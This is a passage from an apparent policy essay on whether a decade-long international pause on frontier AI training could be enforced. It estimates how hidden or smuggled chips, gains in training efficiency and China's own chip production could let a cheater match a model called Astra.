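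But a better training method lets a cheat do the same with fewer chips. Suppose matching Astra takes 100,000 chips today, and the number halves every time efficiency doubles. The table shows how many years would pass before a cheat with a given number of hidden chips could match Astra in the same few months.

| Hidden chips | Efficiency doubles every year | Every two years | Every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
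| 1,000 | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | 19.9 years |
| 10,000 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |
| 50,000 | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |

On these figures, a ten-year pause is plausible if nobody can hide more than about 1,000 chips and efficiency doubles no faster than every 18 months. Training costs may recently have fallen faster than that. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a fall that, if it was about tenfold in three years, means costs halved roughly every 11 months, although some of the fall came from cheaper hardware.

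The table is too pessimistic in two ways. Researchers discover better methods partly by training models, so a pause that took away their chips would slow the gains in efficiency. An evader also gains little by only matching Astra. If a useful violation takes 300,000 chips, the first column rises by 1.6 years and the last by 4.8. But the table covers only evaders in a hurry. An evader with 10,000 chips and four years to spare could do almost as much computing as 100,000 chips do in five months.

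The number of chips someone can hide therefore matters as much as the rate of progress. Fithian thinks a census would find the vast majority of chips, because companies record expensive equipment when they buy it and declare it to reduce their taxes. This is a good argument for companies that have no reason to hide their chips, but a much weaker one for smuggled chips or for a government that wants to keep some in reserve.

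Tom's Hardware cites unnamed sources who claim that smugglers diverted 1.5 million Nvidia AI chips. The number may be wrong, but it shows how accurate a census would have to be. If inspectors found 95 per cent of those chips, the 75,000 they missed would be most of the number it took to train Astra. The last row of the table suggests that the pause could then fail within a few years. Retiring old chips would help only if their owners had declared them.

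Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, since they can never be sure that a country has declared all its old plutonium. But Aschenbrenner says a little cheating mattered less in the 1980s, when each side kept thousands of weapons. A pause on AI leaves no such margin for cheating if the first side to get ahead could win outright.

### China's own chips

Fithian observes that OpenAI alone has more hardware than all of China, so China would struggle to cheat on the necessary scale. That is more reassuring about a race to stay far ahead of everyone than about a single secret training run. In February the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reported an estimate that a new American policy could let China buy just under a million H200 chips. It said this was more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make that year.

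Suppose that Chinese factories made 400,000 chips a year, each with a third of the computing power of the chips that trained Astra. One year's output would be enough for a similar run. Diverting even 5 per cent of it would provide 20,000 chips, equivalent to nearly 7,000 of OpenAI's. So inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories as well as to ASML and TSMC, and the pause could not last a decade if China opposed it.

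The researchers do not claim that it could. They assume that America and China both want to pause if each can be sure that the other has, so their plan is for an assurance game. Holliday says the hardest part may be getting governments to want a pause. Fithian thinks other countries could slow down a superpower that refused to take part, but could not easily stop it.

Chinese chips also have weaknesses. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of a DeepSeek model. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025) said that compute was the only critical resource in which China meaningfully lagged, mainly because it could not make AI chips fast enough. According to Fithian, China can build the second-best kind of lithography machine but still needs some foreign parts.

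This may not remain true for the ten years the pause is supposed to last. Alibaba says it is already training its next Qwen models on chips of its own design, according to an AFP report in The Korea Times, *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Experts told AFP that America's latest restrictions are hurting Chinese labs in the short term but giving Beijing more reason to develop advanced chips. Amodei wants export controls to widen America's lead, but they could make a later agreement harder to enforce by encouraging China to build a supply chain that outsiders cannot see or cut off.
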